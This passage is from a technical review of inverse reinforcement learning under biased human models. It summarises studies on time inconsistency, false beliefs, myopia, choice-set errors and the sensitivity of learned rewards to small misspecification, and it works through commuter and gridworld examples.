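Their learner calculates how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and planner types are, given the path. When a person heads for the café and ends up with a donut, it infers that the person either chooses very noisily or is naive. If they are naive, they must like the café more than the donut shop, since they set out for it, but by a small enough margin that the donut can still tempt them.

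In another example, a person goes to the donut shop on two trips and takes the long way to the café on a third. A learner that ignores time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the third trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner, which accounts for time inconsistency, assigns a 59% probability that the person prefers the café.

The walkers in these examples were simulated, and real people only judged them. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 61%, so the judges may have been evenly split. The learner was also close to undecided. Even close agreement would not show that the inference was right, since the learner and the judges may share an assumption, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement. In a separate experiment, judges who did not know what the walker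 knew wrote explanations in their own words. They cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. A single path can therefore fit several kinds of error, or no error.

### False beliefs about how the world works

A person can plan well and still act badly if they are wrong about what their actions do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that people choose nearly optimally given their own beliefs about the probabilities of each action's outcomes. They first observe a person performing tasks with known goals and find the beliefs that make the person's actions most likely. They then hold those beliefs fixed and infer the reward in a new task.

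The method works better with several known tasks than with one. With only one, it can explain any behaviour as that of a person who expects every action to lead to the best possible next state. That expectation would not fit actions aimed at several different goals. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people's beliefs are close to the truth, which helped when the assumption was correct.

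Reddy and colleagues tested reward learning on simulated people in a small grid. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that these people knew the true dynamics T, failed to learn their rewards. The new method recovered accurate ones. A third method inferred beliefs and rewards together, without any tasks whose goals were known. It beat random guessing but did much worse than the new method. Reddy and colleagues link this weaker result to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour does not separate beliefs from rewards.

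The experiment with real people tested whether inferring players' mistaken beliefs about a game could help them play it. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags, and often crashed. The method inferred that they were acting as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A program then used these inferred beliefs to estimate where each player was trying to go, and adjusted the controls to take the craft there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

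Players may have had false beliefs about the physics, as Reddy and colleagues suppose, or they may have understood the physics but been unable to react in time. Either would make their actions look better suited to a slower game. Reddy and colleagues note that people who know the true dynamics may be unable to plan with them. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would suit either kind of player. The difference hardly matters for predicting a player's next move, but someone trying to get better demonstrations would need to know whether to correct the players' beliefs or slow the game down.

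The method also assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same, so it would not suit the people Abdel Sadek and colleagues study, who are still learning while they make choices.

### What it is worth to know the bias

Chan and colleagues asked how much a learner gains from modeling a person's bias correctly and how much it loses from modeling it incorrectly. They used only simulated people, because experimenters cannot choose a real person's bias and do not know that person's reward.

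Chan and colleagues began with 20 random environments. Each had ten states and two actions, and each action led at random to one of two next states. Three of the states carried rewards, and each reward could take four values, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact probability of every candidate by Bayes' rule, so approximation error could not explain a poor result. They scored the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better. A learner with no data gives each candidate a probability of 1/64 and scores ln 64, or 4.16.

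Chan and colleagues found that some biased people revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational people did when the learner knew exactly which bias they had and how strong it was. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which this happened. Strong optimism (ω = 3.16) gave the best results. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. The comparison with rationality used the best strength of each bias, so it shows that a bias can help but not how often real people's biases would.

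Biased behaviour can be more informative about the reward than rational behaviour, because a rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. For example, a person might choose between an option worth θ, which may be 1, 2 or 3, and an option worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first, so an observer learns nothing about θ from their choices. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on θ, so an observer who sees enough choices can work out θ from the frequency. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while Boltzmann behaviour identifies it completely. But the observer has to know β, since the frequency depends only on the product of β and θ.

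*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) concludes that when people make yes-or-no decisions with incomplete information, their preferences between two kinds of mistake are easier to identify if the decisions are more uncertain. An observer can identify these preferences exactly even if the person does not decide optimally. For example, a doctor's decisions about doubtful cases reveal more about how they weigh a missed illness against a needless treatment than their decision to treat an obviously sick patient.

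The second environment was a five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two rewards. A step went in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise, and falling into a hole carried a penalty of 10 units. In one layout, a rational person always took a detour around a hole to reach the larger reward, whether the smaller one was worth 0 or 1. A myopic person who planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward if it was worth 1. The learner could therefore infer something about the smaller reward's value from the myopic person's behaviour, but not from the rational person's.

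The third was a driving simulator. A driver wants to keep a speed near 1.2 and move into the right-hand lane, where two cars are travelling at 0.8. The learner has to infer the driver's weight on speed, which is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. It is given the rest of the driver's reward and the number of steps ahead the driver plans. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight. One who plans three or five steps ahead does the same when the weight is low, but goes off the road to overtake the front car when the weight is high enough.

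| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The last column converts each score back into a probability. With the far-sighted driver, the learner assigns 25% to each of the four weights. The other scores would be expected if two of the four weights led the three-step driver to overtake, and only one led the five-step driver to do so. With the three-step driver, the learner could then always narrow the four candidates to two, for a loss of ln 2 = 0.693. With the five-step driver, it would identify the weight a quarter of the time and otherwise have three candidates left, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 = 0.824.

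Chan and colleagues repeated the driving test with a faster method that returns a single best estimate of the reward. The similarity between the estimated and true weights (1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.999 for the three-step driver to 0.350 for the seven-step driver. The test favored the method, because its search started at the true weights.

These gains disappeared when the learner had the wrong model. Chan and colleagues gave it the usual Boltzmann model, with β set to 10, and had it learn from people with other biases. Its errors were much larger than the differences between one correctly modelled bias and another, and in some cases it scored worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. This can happen because log loss penalises confident errors. A learner that assigns the true reward a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9, compared with 4.16 for one that has seen no behaviour. In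 the grid, for example, a person who planned at most four steps ahead walked to a nearby reward because the larger one was beyond their horizon. The Boltzmann learner inferred that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the larger one.

An approximately correct model often avoided this. In many cases a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still beat the Boltzmann learner. So did one that modelled myopia as a low γ when the person looked a fixed number of steps ahead, and one that made the opposite mistake. But a learner needs a precise model to benefit from the extra information in biased behaviour, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan later showed that even a small error in the model can sometimes ruin the inferred reward.

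A wrong model may also fit the behaviour badly, which would give an auditor some warning. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice. They gave a standard learner the driver's true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount factor. Even the best-fitting simulated driver drove more erratically than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly avoided one of them. A learner with a more flexible reward might have fitted the driver's path better by absorbing more of the error, so a good fit would not have shown that the learned reward was free of error.

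Banerjee and colleagues also estimated attention biases directly, from the behaviour of 1,000 simulated drivers with known rewards. They estimated the tendency to overlook traffic cones more accurately than the tendency to overlook parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even a driver inclined to overlook one usually attends to it, so the bias seldom affects the driver's path.

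### Tests on real people

Experiments with real people usually set the reward so that it is known. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people to imagine returning a rental car as a traffic light turned yellow. Stopping meant a late fee, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating was cheaper on average. With the payoffs fixed, a Boltzmann model cannot give the worse option a probability above one half, so its best fit is β = 0, which makes both options equally likely. A model with loss aversion and exaggerated small probabilities predicted the choices better. Calling these choices mistakes assumes that the participants cared only about the money, but some may have preferred not to risk running a red light.

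Chess also has an agreed goal. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) treats a weak player as someone who stops calculating early, instead of as a strong player with added noise. Its model did as well as or better than Boltzmann models at predicting human chess moves and at two other prediction tasks, and the amount of calculation it inferred was related to players' skill. People have no such agreed goal for deciding who should receive a kidney. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) models the rules of thumb people use when comparing patients, and predicts their decisions at least as accurately as earlier models did. Predicting these decisions accurately does not show which of the rules people would want a machine to follow.

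*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) inferred rewards from the behaviour of 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people plan over the whole future. Kim and colleagues' learner combined several planners that shared one reward but planned different distances ahead, in a mix that depended on the situation. On new episodes, its top prediction was right 65% of the time for pedestrians and 72% for drivers, compared with 55% and 63% for the standard method. A network that copied people's actions without learning a reward was more accurate than both, at 69% and 79%.

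The learned rewards changed much less than the predictions. Rewards from the new and standard methods correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two runs of the new method with different random starting points agreed only slightly better, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Limited foresight may therefore have done little to distort the standard method's rewards in these tasks, or both methods may have absorbed the same errors. The participants' true rewards are unknown, so the comparison cannot show which explanation is correct.

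Kim and colleagues also looked for signs that the planning distances they inferred were real. Drivers' inferred planning distances changed more when another car was near if they scored higher on a questionnaire about impulsive action, with a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for game score. The correlation was weaker among pedestrians and not statistically significant. For drivers, this measure also agreed poorly between training runs. Kim and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to put the same people under time pressure and see whether the inferred distance shrinks.

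## How far a slightly wrong model of the person distorts the reward

No model of human error will match a person exactly, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people should usually lead to better rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), however, conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very small error in the model can cause a very large error in the reward. Both conclusions rest on proofs, which are compatible because they measure error differently and allow different sets of possible rewards.

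### A tiny model error that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues describe a reward by one or more numbers, written θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The learner picks the θ that makes the person's actions most probable under its model. The reward error is the squared distance between that θ and the true one. For the model error they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the person takes action a with probability P(a), and the model predicts M(a) when given the true reward, the divergence is

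$$D = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{M(a)}$$

It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the model gives less probability to things the person often does.

Hong and colleagues first prove a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, a person can stay within that limit in every state and under every reward and still have a true reward far from the inferred one. The squared error between the two rewards can be more than half the largest possible.

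Suppose a person can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, where a θ near 1 means they like high settings and a θ near 0 means they like low ones. This person likes low settings, but a quirk makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within a certain sliver of the dial close to 1. The learner sees a single setting, which falls in that sliver, and infers a θ near 1. If the sliver is a trillionth of the dial wide, the person still lands in it less than once in a thousand tries, and D is only about 0.01.

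The person in this proof is contrived. Their quirk appears exactly where the learner happened to observe them, and the observed action is nothing like what they usually do. Hong and colleagues therefore doubt that such cases arise in practice and look for conditions that exclude them.

### A bound on the average error

Their condition is strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, and the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as θ rises can't become more attractive again as θ rises further. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. If both the person and the model satisfy the condition, then on average over data sets

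$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\bar D$$

where θ̂ is the inferred value, θ* is the true one, and D̄ is the divergence averaged over the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, the learner infers the reward that minimizes the misfit, which is the average of −ln M(a) over the person's actions. Even an exact model of the person has some misfit, because people are partly random, and no model can have less. At the true reward, the learner's model has a misfit exactly D̄ above that minimum, so the inferred reward can lower the misfit by at most D̄. Because of the curvature, any θ at a distance x from the best-fitting one has a misfit at least cx²/2 higher. When x is the distance between the true and inferred rewards, cx²/2 is therefore at most D̄, which gives the bound.

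The commuter example shows how useful the bound is. Suppose the only unknown is the extra value of the slow road, which lies between −3 and 3 and is truly −1. For the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, c is about 0.045 over this range. A commuter who expected closures on 2% of days would take the slow road 29% of the time, while the model predicts 27%. D is then about 0.0015, and the bound limits the error to 0.25 units. The learner would infer −0.88, an error of 0.12. For the original commuter, who expected closures on 40% of days, D is 0.61 and the error is 2.4 units. The bound allows an error of 5.2 on a scale only 6 units long, so it barely constrains the error.

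Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, then

$$\bar D \;\le\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. The bound shrinks in proportion to the mistake, but it can start out enormous. With five actions, a top reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it comes to 500, which excludes nothing of interest. A similar bound holds for false beliefs about what actions do.

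Log-concavity can fail in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which the best move from the centre is up when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could get a disastrous reward without noticing.

### Experiments with grids, a lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested whether reward error grows smoothly with model error under more natural biases. Three of their experiments used grids of eight squares by four, with a goal worth 3, lava worth nothing and a waypoint worth 1. Anyone who entered the lava or the waypoint stayed there, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. The learner had to infer only the goal's value, and it tried 64 values between 1 and 4. The simulated people either underestimated how often moves went wrong or discounted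 the future too steeply. Their long-run behaviour was calculated exactly, so sampling noise did not affect the results. The reward error rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, where the learner tried 32 values for the unknown position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft, and others had not finished learning to fly. Hong and colleagues repeated each estimate with ten separate samples of 10,000 observations.

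For the last experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then changed the learner's model of the human in steps, from a near-optimal pilot to a copy of the human policy. The reward error shrank without sudden jumps as the model got closer to the human policy.

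This result is encouraging, but the model of the person moved in a straight line towards the correct one. A researcher who corrects one bias and leaves three others in place may not be moving along that line. Chan and colleagues' simulations give the encouraging result some independent support, since an approximately correct model of a bias often beat the standard model. A more serious limit is that the reward in all these experiments had only one unknown number, and the errors that worry Skalse and Abate require more than one.

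### Comparing how two rewards rank policies

Skalse and Abate object to measuring reward error by the distance between numbers. Multiplying a reward by a thousand moves it a long way but changes no decision. Conversely, a reward of 0.01 for the slow road and a reward of −0.01 are very close together, and they recommend opposite roads. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure called STARC, which depends on how two rewards rank all possible policies. It takes three steps:

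1. Remove from each reward everything that makes no difference to the ranking of policies, apart from its overall size.
2. Rescale what is left to length 1.
3. Take half the distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, which means that they are roughly unrelated. The distance also limits the harm from using the wrong reward. Suppose a system switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because the learned reward scores π₂ at least as highly. If J(π) is the true reward that a policy earns on average, then

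$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\, d$$

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. There is a matching lower bound on the worst case, so a large distance means that some such switch would do real harm.

In the commuter's choice between two roads, the inferred value of −0.88 is at distance 0 from the true value of −1, because both favour the fast road. The inferred value of 1.39 is at distance 1, because it favours the slow road.

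By this measure, no continuous model of behaviour is robust to small changes in what the person does. A continuous model is one that predicts nearly the same behaviour from nearly the same reward, as the Boltzmann formula does. Under that formula, someone who values the slow road at 0.01 takes it on 50.25% of days, and someone who values it at −0.01 takes it on 49.75%. A slight error in the observed frequency is enough to mistake one person for the other, although their rewards are at the maximum STARC distance. Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, because swapping values of 10.01 and 10 for the two roads also reverses the ranking while barely changing the behaviour.

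A person who is almost indifferent between two roads and a careless person with a strong preference could behave in the same way. The first loses almost nothing by taking the wrong road, but for the second it would be a serious mistake. The case for STARC is strongest when nobody knows how careful the person is.

### Potential shaping and the wrong discount factor

Errors in the discount factor are more troubling, because they can matter even when the person's preferences are strong. They involve the bonus described earlier, which a person collects on arriving in a state and gives back on leaving. Researchers call this potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

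$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.90, and Φ is 1,000 in one state and 0 in all others. Shaping adds 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 to the reward for entering that state and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving it one step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, the subtraction is 900, so the two cancel and no choice changes. The original and shaped rewards therefore fit the behaviour equally well under the assumed discount factor.

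If the true discount factor is 0.95, the cost of leaving counts as 950, and every visit carries a net penalty of 50:

$$(0.90 - 0.95) \times 1{,}000 = -50$$

If the real rewards in the task are near 1, this penalty far outweighs them. A system that plans with the correct discount factor and the shaped reward will avoid the state almost regardless of what is in it. Reducing the mistake from 0.05 to 0.001 doesn't remove the problem, because a Φ of 50,000 produces the same penalty.

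Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment where actions make a difference, if the assumed and true discount factors differ at all, no model unaffected by potential shaping can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the learned and true rewards. The result covers perfect planners, Boltzmann-rational ones and most others that discount exponentially. It contradicts their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which presumed that nearly equal discount factors would lead to similar rankings.

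The same result has been proved for false assumptions about what actions lead to. Suppose the learner believes that the commuter's fast road closes on 10% of days. A reward of 1 when the road is open and −5 when it is closed averages 0.4, as does a reward of −1 when it is open and 13 when it is closed, so the learner cannot use the commuter's trips to choose between them. If the road in fact never closes, it is worth 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

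By contrast, a wrong rationality parameter is harmless by this measure, because it changes only the size of the inferred reward and not the ranking of policies. The size does matter to a system that trades reward against staying close to its starting behaviour, since doubling the reward doubles the optimisation strength. The result also assumes that the parameter is the same in every state, so it does not cover someone who chooses carefully by day and carelessly at night.

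The 2023 paper also proves that a Boltzmann learner will identify the best actions correctly if, in every state, the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. The learner may still rank the remaining policies wrongly. The commuter doesn't meet this condition, because they take the worse road on 80% of days.

### Where the two sides part

Potential shaping also explains how both sets of proofs can be right. Two rewards that differ only by shaping produce identical behaviour, so the log-probability of every action is constant along the line between them. Its curvature there is zero, so no positive c exists and Hong and colleagues' bound does not apply. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits the data best, which again excludes shaping. Skalse and Abate say that this assumption is false in most real problems, and that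 log-concavity is an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

How much a slightly wrong model of the person distorts the reward depends on which rewards the learner can consider. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.95 chooses between a reward known to be worth 1 now and an unknown reward in ten steps' time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 will overestimate the later reward by a factor of (0.95/0.90)¹⁰, or 72%. One that assumes 0.94 will overestimate it by 11%. Because the learner has only one unknown number to estimate, it cannot add a bonus of 1,000 to some state, and the error shrinks steadily as the assumption improves, as in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

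Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may remove some of their negative results. For example, if only one kind of step can carry a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. They also describe their analysis as worst-case, meaning that one bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. A learner that favours small or simple rewards might seldom choose a bad one. But restricting the rewards helps only if the true reward satisfies the restriction, and behaviour cannot confirm that assumption either.

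Hong and colleagues' optimism therefore seems justified for a task with a few known features, such as a robot arm whose engineers can list everything that matters, but it is much harder to justify for a large neural network that can represent almost any reward. Neither side has measured how often ordinary learners trained on ordinary human data end up with the bad rewards that are possible in the worst case.

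### Wrong assumptions about the available options

A learner can also be wrong about what the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a liking for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

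They simulated such errors in four grids containing lava and a goal worth 2. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and the robot assumed the route was chosen from a different set. The table shows how much true reward the robot lost on average compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Each row covers 24 random cases.

| Could the person choose the best route? | Routes the robot assumed | Average loss |
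|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's and some extra | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's and some extra | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The average in the last row comes largely from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. In these cases, the person had only bad routes and chose the least bad one. The robot's list of the person's options left out the worse routes and included better ones that the person did not have. The chosen route therefore looked like the worst available, and the robot inferred that the person wanted to walk a long way through lava.

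The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the sets turns a loss into an equal gain. When both kinds of mistake are equally likely, their effects cancel on average. A negative loss means the mistaken robot did better than the informed one because its error happened to push it towards the true reward.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This would avoid the disasters in the last row, but not the mistake about the peanuts, where the robot's list was too long. Most of their option sets were random. In one case with a more realistic bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and the robot's loss was 0.67.

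### More demonstrations do not correct a mistaken expert

Varied environments can resolve some of the ambiguity, including the kind that shaping causes. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, so that it can pick the most informative ones. In a test with 100 random mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes with unreachable goals, where an expert's aimless wandering shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

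The expert in those tests planned as the learner assumed. When the expert does not, Villin and colleagues report that their guarantees still hold with an additional error. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the reward that a system loses by relying on the learned reward is at most about

$$\frac{C_1}{N} + C_2\,\varepsilon$$

Here N is the number of demonstrations, C₁ and C₂ do not depend on N, and ε is the true reward that the expert loses through mistakes, in the environment where that loss is largest. More demonstrations shrink only the first term. They do not reduce ε, because it depends on the expert and not on the data.

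Even this guarantee covers only mild mistakes. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert acts in every environment exactly like a noisily optimal planner with one slightly different reward. This could describe someone who has slightly misunderstood the task, but not the commuter, who takes the slow road without a live map and the fast road with one. No single reward for the roads explains both choices. Skalse and Abate's theorems suggest why the assumption is needed. They show that a Boltzmann learner can be sure of a nearly correct ranking only if the person acts exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person with a similar ranking would.

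### What a good fit to behaviour certifies

Hong and colleagues' bound does not let an auditor trust a learned reward just because the model predicts the person well. The D in the bound compares the person with the model's predictions at the true reward, which the auditor does not have. The auditor can only measure the fit at the learned reward, and the learner chose that reward to make the fit good. For the original commuter, the divergence is zero at the learned reward but 0.61 at the true reward.

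A good fit shows that the assumed planner and the learned reward together reproduce what the person did under the conditions the learner observed. It is evidence about the reward alone only if the auditor has separate grounds for the assumed discount factor, dynamics and options. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when the standard models are correct, the remaining ambiguity does no harm in the environment where the learning took place, but even then nothing guarantees a good result in a new one.

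An auditor can still find out which conclusions depend on a doubtful assumption by refitting the reward under several versions of it. Suppose the later reward in the ten-step choice is worth 2. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 will infer 2.00, while assuming 0.94 gives 2.22 and assuming 0.90 gives 3.43. All three fit the person's choices equally well. Every inferred value is above 1, so the auditor can rely on the later reward being worth more than 1 if the true discount factor lies in this range. Whether it is worth more than 3 depends on which discount factor is right. To settle that, the auditor could offer the same reward after five steps and after twenty, since a learner with the wrong discount factor would need a different value for it at each delay.

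## Learning a person's pattern of mistakes from tasks whose goal is known

A reward learner can try to measure how a person errs instead of assuming it. In tasks where the goal is known, it identifies how the person's actions fall short of that goal. It then uses this pattern of errors to interpret their behaviour in tasks where the goal is unknown. This procedure can be called known-goal calibration. Reddy and colleagues used it for one kind of error, false beliefs about what actions do.

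Suppose the commuter also delivers parcels, and the pay makes an open fast road worth 1 unit to them, a closed one −5 and the slow road 0. On delivery days they still take the slow road 80% of the time. With a β of 1, this reveals that they expect closures on 40% of days, so the fast road seems worth −1.4 units to them. At weekends the same person chooses between the fast road and a coast road of unknown value v, and takes the coast road 90% of the time. By the Boltzmann formula, the coast road seems ln 9, or 2.2 units, better than the fast road, so

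$$v = -1.4 + 2.2 = 0.8$$

A learner that assumed the commuter knew the fast road was open would start from 1 instead of −1.4 and infer that the coast road is worth 3.2 instead of 0.8. The two estimates lead to different routes, because the coast road is better than an open fast road at 3.2 but worse at 0.8.

The calculation assumes that on delivery days the commuter cares only about the pay. It also assumes that they expect as many closures at weekends as during the week and choose just as carefully.

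### Two algorithms and their assumptions

Shah and colleagues wanted a learner that could pick up any kind of error without a list of candidates such as myopia or false beliefs, so they had a neural network learn the whole planner. The network takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Its layers are modeled on repeated use of the Bellman equation, but training can change what they compute. The same training method can also hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the network's output matches what the demonstrator did.

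Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the planner can be any function, any reward can explain the demonstrator's behavior, so Shah and colleagues needed further assumptions. Both of their algorithms assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. This excludes a planner that works differently in every maze, but it still allows the reversed planner, which consistently seeks the worst outcome under a reversed reward.

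To exclude that planner too, one algorithm assumes that the learner knows the rewards in some of the tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then freezes it and infers the rewards in the others. The other algorithm has no known rewards and assumes instead that the demonstrator is close to optimal:

1. Simulate an optimal agent in random environments and train the network to imitate it.
2. Hold the network fixed and infer a first set of rewards from the real demonstrations.
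3. Adjust the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations better.

The last step does not force the planner to stay near-optimal, so the algorithm relies on training to end with a planner close to the initial one.

### Results with twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on random 14 by 14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. They simulated twelve demonstrators. Six always took the action that seemed best to them. These were an optimal demonstrator, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner, an overconfident demonstrator that overestimated the chance that a move would have its most likely result, and an underconfident one that underestimated this chance. The other six were noisy versions of these, which chose actions by the Boltzmann formula.

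Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. The algorithm with known rewards learned the planner from 7,000 of them and inferred the rewards in the remaining 1,000. The other algorithm received all 8,000 without rewards, and its first step used another 7,000 policies simulated from an optimal agent. To score an inferred reward, Shah and colleagues planned optimally with it and measured how much of the attainable true reward the resulting policy collected.

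They also trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then inferred rewards without adapting it to the demonstrator. These versions and the algorithms all share the network's weaknesses, so comparing them shows how much learning the planner helps. In the last row of the table, an exact planner that models an optimal demonstrator replaces the network. The averages over all twelve demonstrators come from the paper, and the last two columns average its figures for each group of six.

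| Learner | All twelve | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator | 79.7% | 75% | 85% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 87% | 92% |
| Planner learned without known rewards, from a rational start | 86.4% | 87% | 86% |
| The same, without the rational start | 2.6% | 3% | 3% |
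| Exact planner | 71.9% | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but its advantage over assuming optimality came entirely from the noisy demonstrators. When demonstrators were biased but not noisy, assuming they were optimal worked equally well. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square and stays there still reveals which square is best, and a system that knows the best square can collect most of the reward. A learner can therefore score well while misjudging the other six squares.

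Learning a bias helped most clearly with the noisy hyperbolic discounters. Calibration on known rewards recovered about 99% of the attainable reward from them, compared with about 76% for the Boltzmann assumption and 52% for the assumption of optimality. With the overconfident demonstrator, however, the algorithm that had known rewards recovered 82%, less than the 87% recovered by the one without them. Shah and colleagues think the second algorithm gained from starting with a rational planner, which was nearly right for most of these demonstrators.

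Learning the planner also loses some reward, because a neural network plans imperfectly. With the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and the learned ones about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, that the exact planner did better with demonstrators who made no random errors. With the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, it recovered only 8.7%, while both learned planners recovered 91%. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done better than all of them, but the comparison did not include one.

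### Good predictions from a useless reward

Shah and colleagues also measured how well each learner predicted the demonstrator's actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The results for the optimal demonstrator matter most to an auditor.

| Learner | Attainable reward recovered | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned without known rewards, from a rational start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
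| Learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned without known rewards or a rational start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

For the optimal demonstrator, the learner with the worst reward predicted actions most accurately, and the one with the best reward was the least accurate. Across all twelve demonstrators, the learner without a rational start was the most accurate and the exact planner the least, so an auditor who saw only the accuracies would have approved the wrong learner every time. The exact planner's accuracy stayed between 20% and 26%, while the share of reward it recovered ranged from 9% to 99%.

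The planner and the reward produce the predictions together, so training that adjusts both at once can settle on any pair that reproduces the behaviour, including one in which both are reversed. A reversed pair would predict well even in a grid with new walls, but a system that maximised its reward would go to the wrong squares. The learner without a rational start recovered the same 2.6% from every demonstrator, which suggests that the policy derived from its reward hardly depended on the demonstrator.

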